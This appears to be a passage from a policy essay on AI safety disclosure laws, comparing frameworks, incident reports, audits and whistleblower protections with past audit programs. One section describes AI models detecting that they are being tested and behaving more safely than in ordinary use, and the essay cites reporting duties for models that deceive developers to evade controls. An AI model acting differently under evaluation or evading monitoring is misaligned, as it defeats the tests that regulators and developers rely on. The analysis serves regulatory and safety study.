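Since every large developer has to publish a framework, readers can learn about a developer only from what its framework contains. The penalty for breaking a framework should make a strong promise more credible, an example of what Imbrie and colleagues at CSET call "tying hands". But it also makes strong promises riskier to write. A developer that promises to run ten specific tests before every release breaks its promise if it skips any of them, whereas a promise of "appropriate testing" is hard to break. Careful developers may therefore write vaguer frameworks than they would have without the law, unless customers or regulators reward them for being specific.

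Incident reports could be more revealing, because they concern what models have done. The Illinois bill gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state will then publish a yearly report that totals the incidents and leaves out developers' names. This may help legislators see which dangers are growing, but customers won't learn which developer had the most incidents. The attorney general will know, and could use the information to decide whom to investigate.

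Checking whether the documents are accurate will be harder than it was for audits or seals. Duflo and colleagues could measure a plant's emissions again, and Edelman could count the junk mail a site sent. Nobody can directly measure how likely a model is to contribute to 50 deaths, and incidents of that size should be too rare to show which developer's assurances were sound. Researchers could repeat some of the developers' reported tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This would catch false reports of test results, but it could not show whether the tests measured the right danger.

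The laws also have no obvious comparison group. Duflo and colleagues left half the plants in their study under the old rules, but the leading AI developers sell their models in all three states and in Europe, so the laws will apply to nearly all of them at about the same time. If incidents become rarer after 2028, the audits may be the cause, but so may better safety research or the developers' fear of bad publicity.

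If a developer shelved a planned release because of its own safety tests, without any law requiring it to, that wouldn't show that legally requiring developers to display test results would have the same effect elsewhere. A developer willing to delay a product has a use for accurate tests, but one that tests only because it must has a reason to choose tests its model will pass.

### When a model recognises the test

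Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. Similarly, an AI model may act more safely in a test than in ordinary use if it detects that it is being tested. It may detect this because the questions look artificial or because it seems to have an unlikely opportunity to misbehave. This can happen without the developer intending it or knowing about it.

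In the earlier approval example, 80% of systems are safe, every safe system passes the test and half of the unsafe ones fail, so a system that passes is 89% likely to be safe. If half of the unsafe systems that would have failed instead recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only a quarter of unsafe systems, and a system that passes is 84% likely to be safe. The test's maximum value falls from 3 per system to 1.5, although it costs as much to run as before. If every unsafe system recognises the test and behaves well, a pass is no evidence of safety.

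A regulator that doesn't know unsafe systems can recognise its test may do harm as well as waste money. When 95% of systems are safe, a safe system brings a benefit of 10 and an unsafe one does harm of 300, the regulator should refuse every system unless it has evidence of safety. The original test provided just enough evidence. If half of the unsafe systems that would have failed now recognise the test and pass, the regulator still approves every system that passes. The average result is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.0375 × 300 = −1.75 per system, before the cost of the test, compared with 0 if the regulator had refused them all.

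Unannounced visits worked in Gujarat because the plants could not predict them. They would not solve this problem for AI, since a model can pick up clues from the test itself that it is being tested. A second evaluator repeating the test will get the same misleading result if the model recognises it again. Tests that closely resemble ordinary use should be harder to recognise. Records of a model's behaviour in real use avoid the problem almost entirely, but they come too late to prevent the first accident.

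The Illinois bill makes some use of this kind of evidence. It requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Developers can therefore look for deception in tests without having to report every case as an incident.

### Safety, information, both or neither

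The table sorts the main duties by what they could plausibly produce. The sorting is a judgement based on the laws' design, since most are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Where states differ on details, the table follows the Illinois bill.

| Duty | Likely product | What nobody has yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Registering owners, addresses and contacts | Neither, though it helps the state to enforce other duties | Whether it makes enforcement faster |
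| Publishing basic facts, such as a model's release date and languages | Neither | Whether anyone uses them to judge safety |
| Publishing a safety framework | Information about promises, and safety if the developer would otherwise do less | Whether developers with stronger frameworks have safer models |
| Summarising risk assessments and their results | Both, if the tests are sound | How often required tests lead a developer to change or delay a model |
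| Yearly outside audit | Both, if the auditor is candid | Whether auditors whom developers choose will report serious failings |
| Reporting serious incidents | Information, mainly for the state | Whether developers report the incidents that embarrass them |
| Protecting employees who report dangers | Information, and a higher chance of catching false statements | How many employees will come forward |

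The duties that produce neither safety nor information are among the cheapest, since a developer can list its addresses or its model's languages in an afternoon. The audit is likely to cost much more, and of all the duties it most resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. Whether it becomes an expensive formality depends largely on matters the Illinois bill leaves open, such as how often anyone will check the auditors' work.

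Protecting employees who raise concerns may be more effective than its low cost suggests. An auditor visits for a limited time and sees the documents it asks for, while an engineer may know that a test was badly run or that managers ignored its result. The Illinois bill forbids developers from punishing employees who take such concerns to the state, and it requires large developers to let employees raise them anonymously inside the company. If these protections make a false statement more likely to be discovered, they raise the expected penalty for one without making an honest developer's display more expensive.
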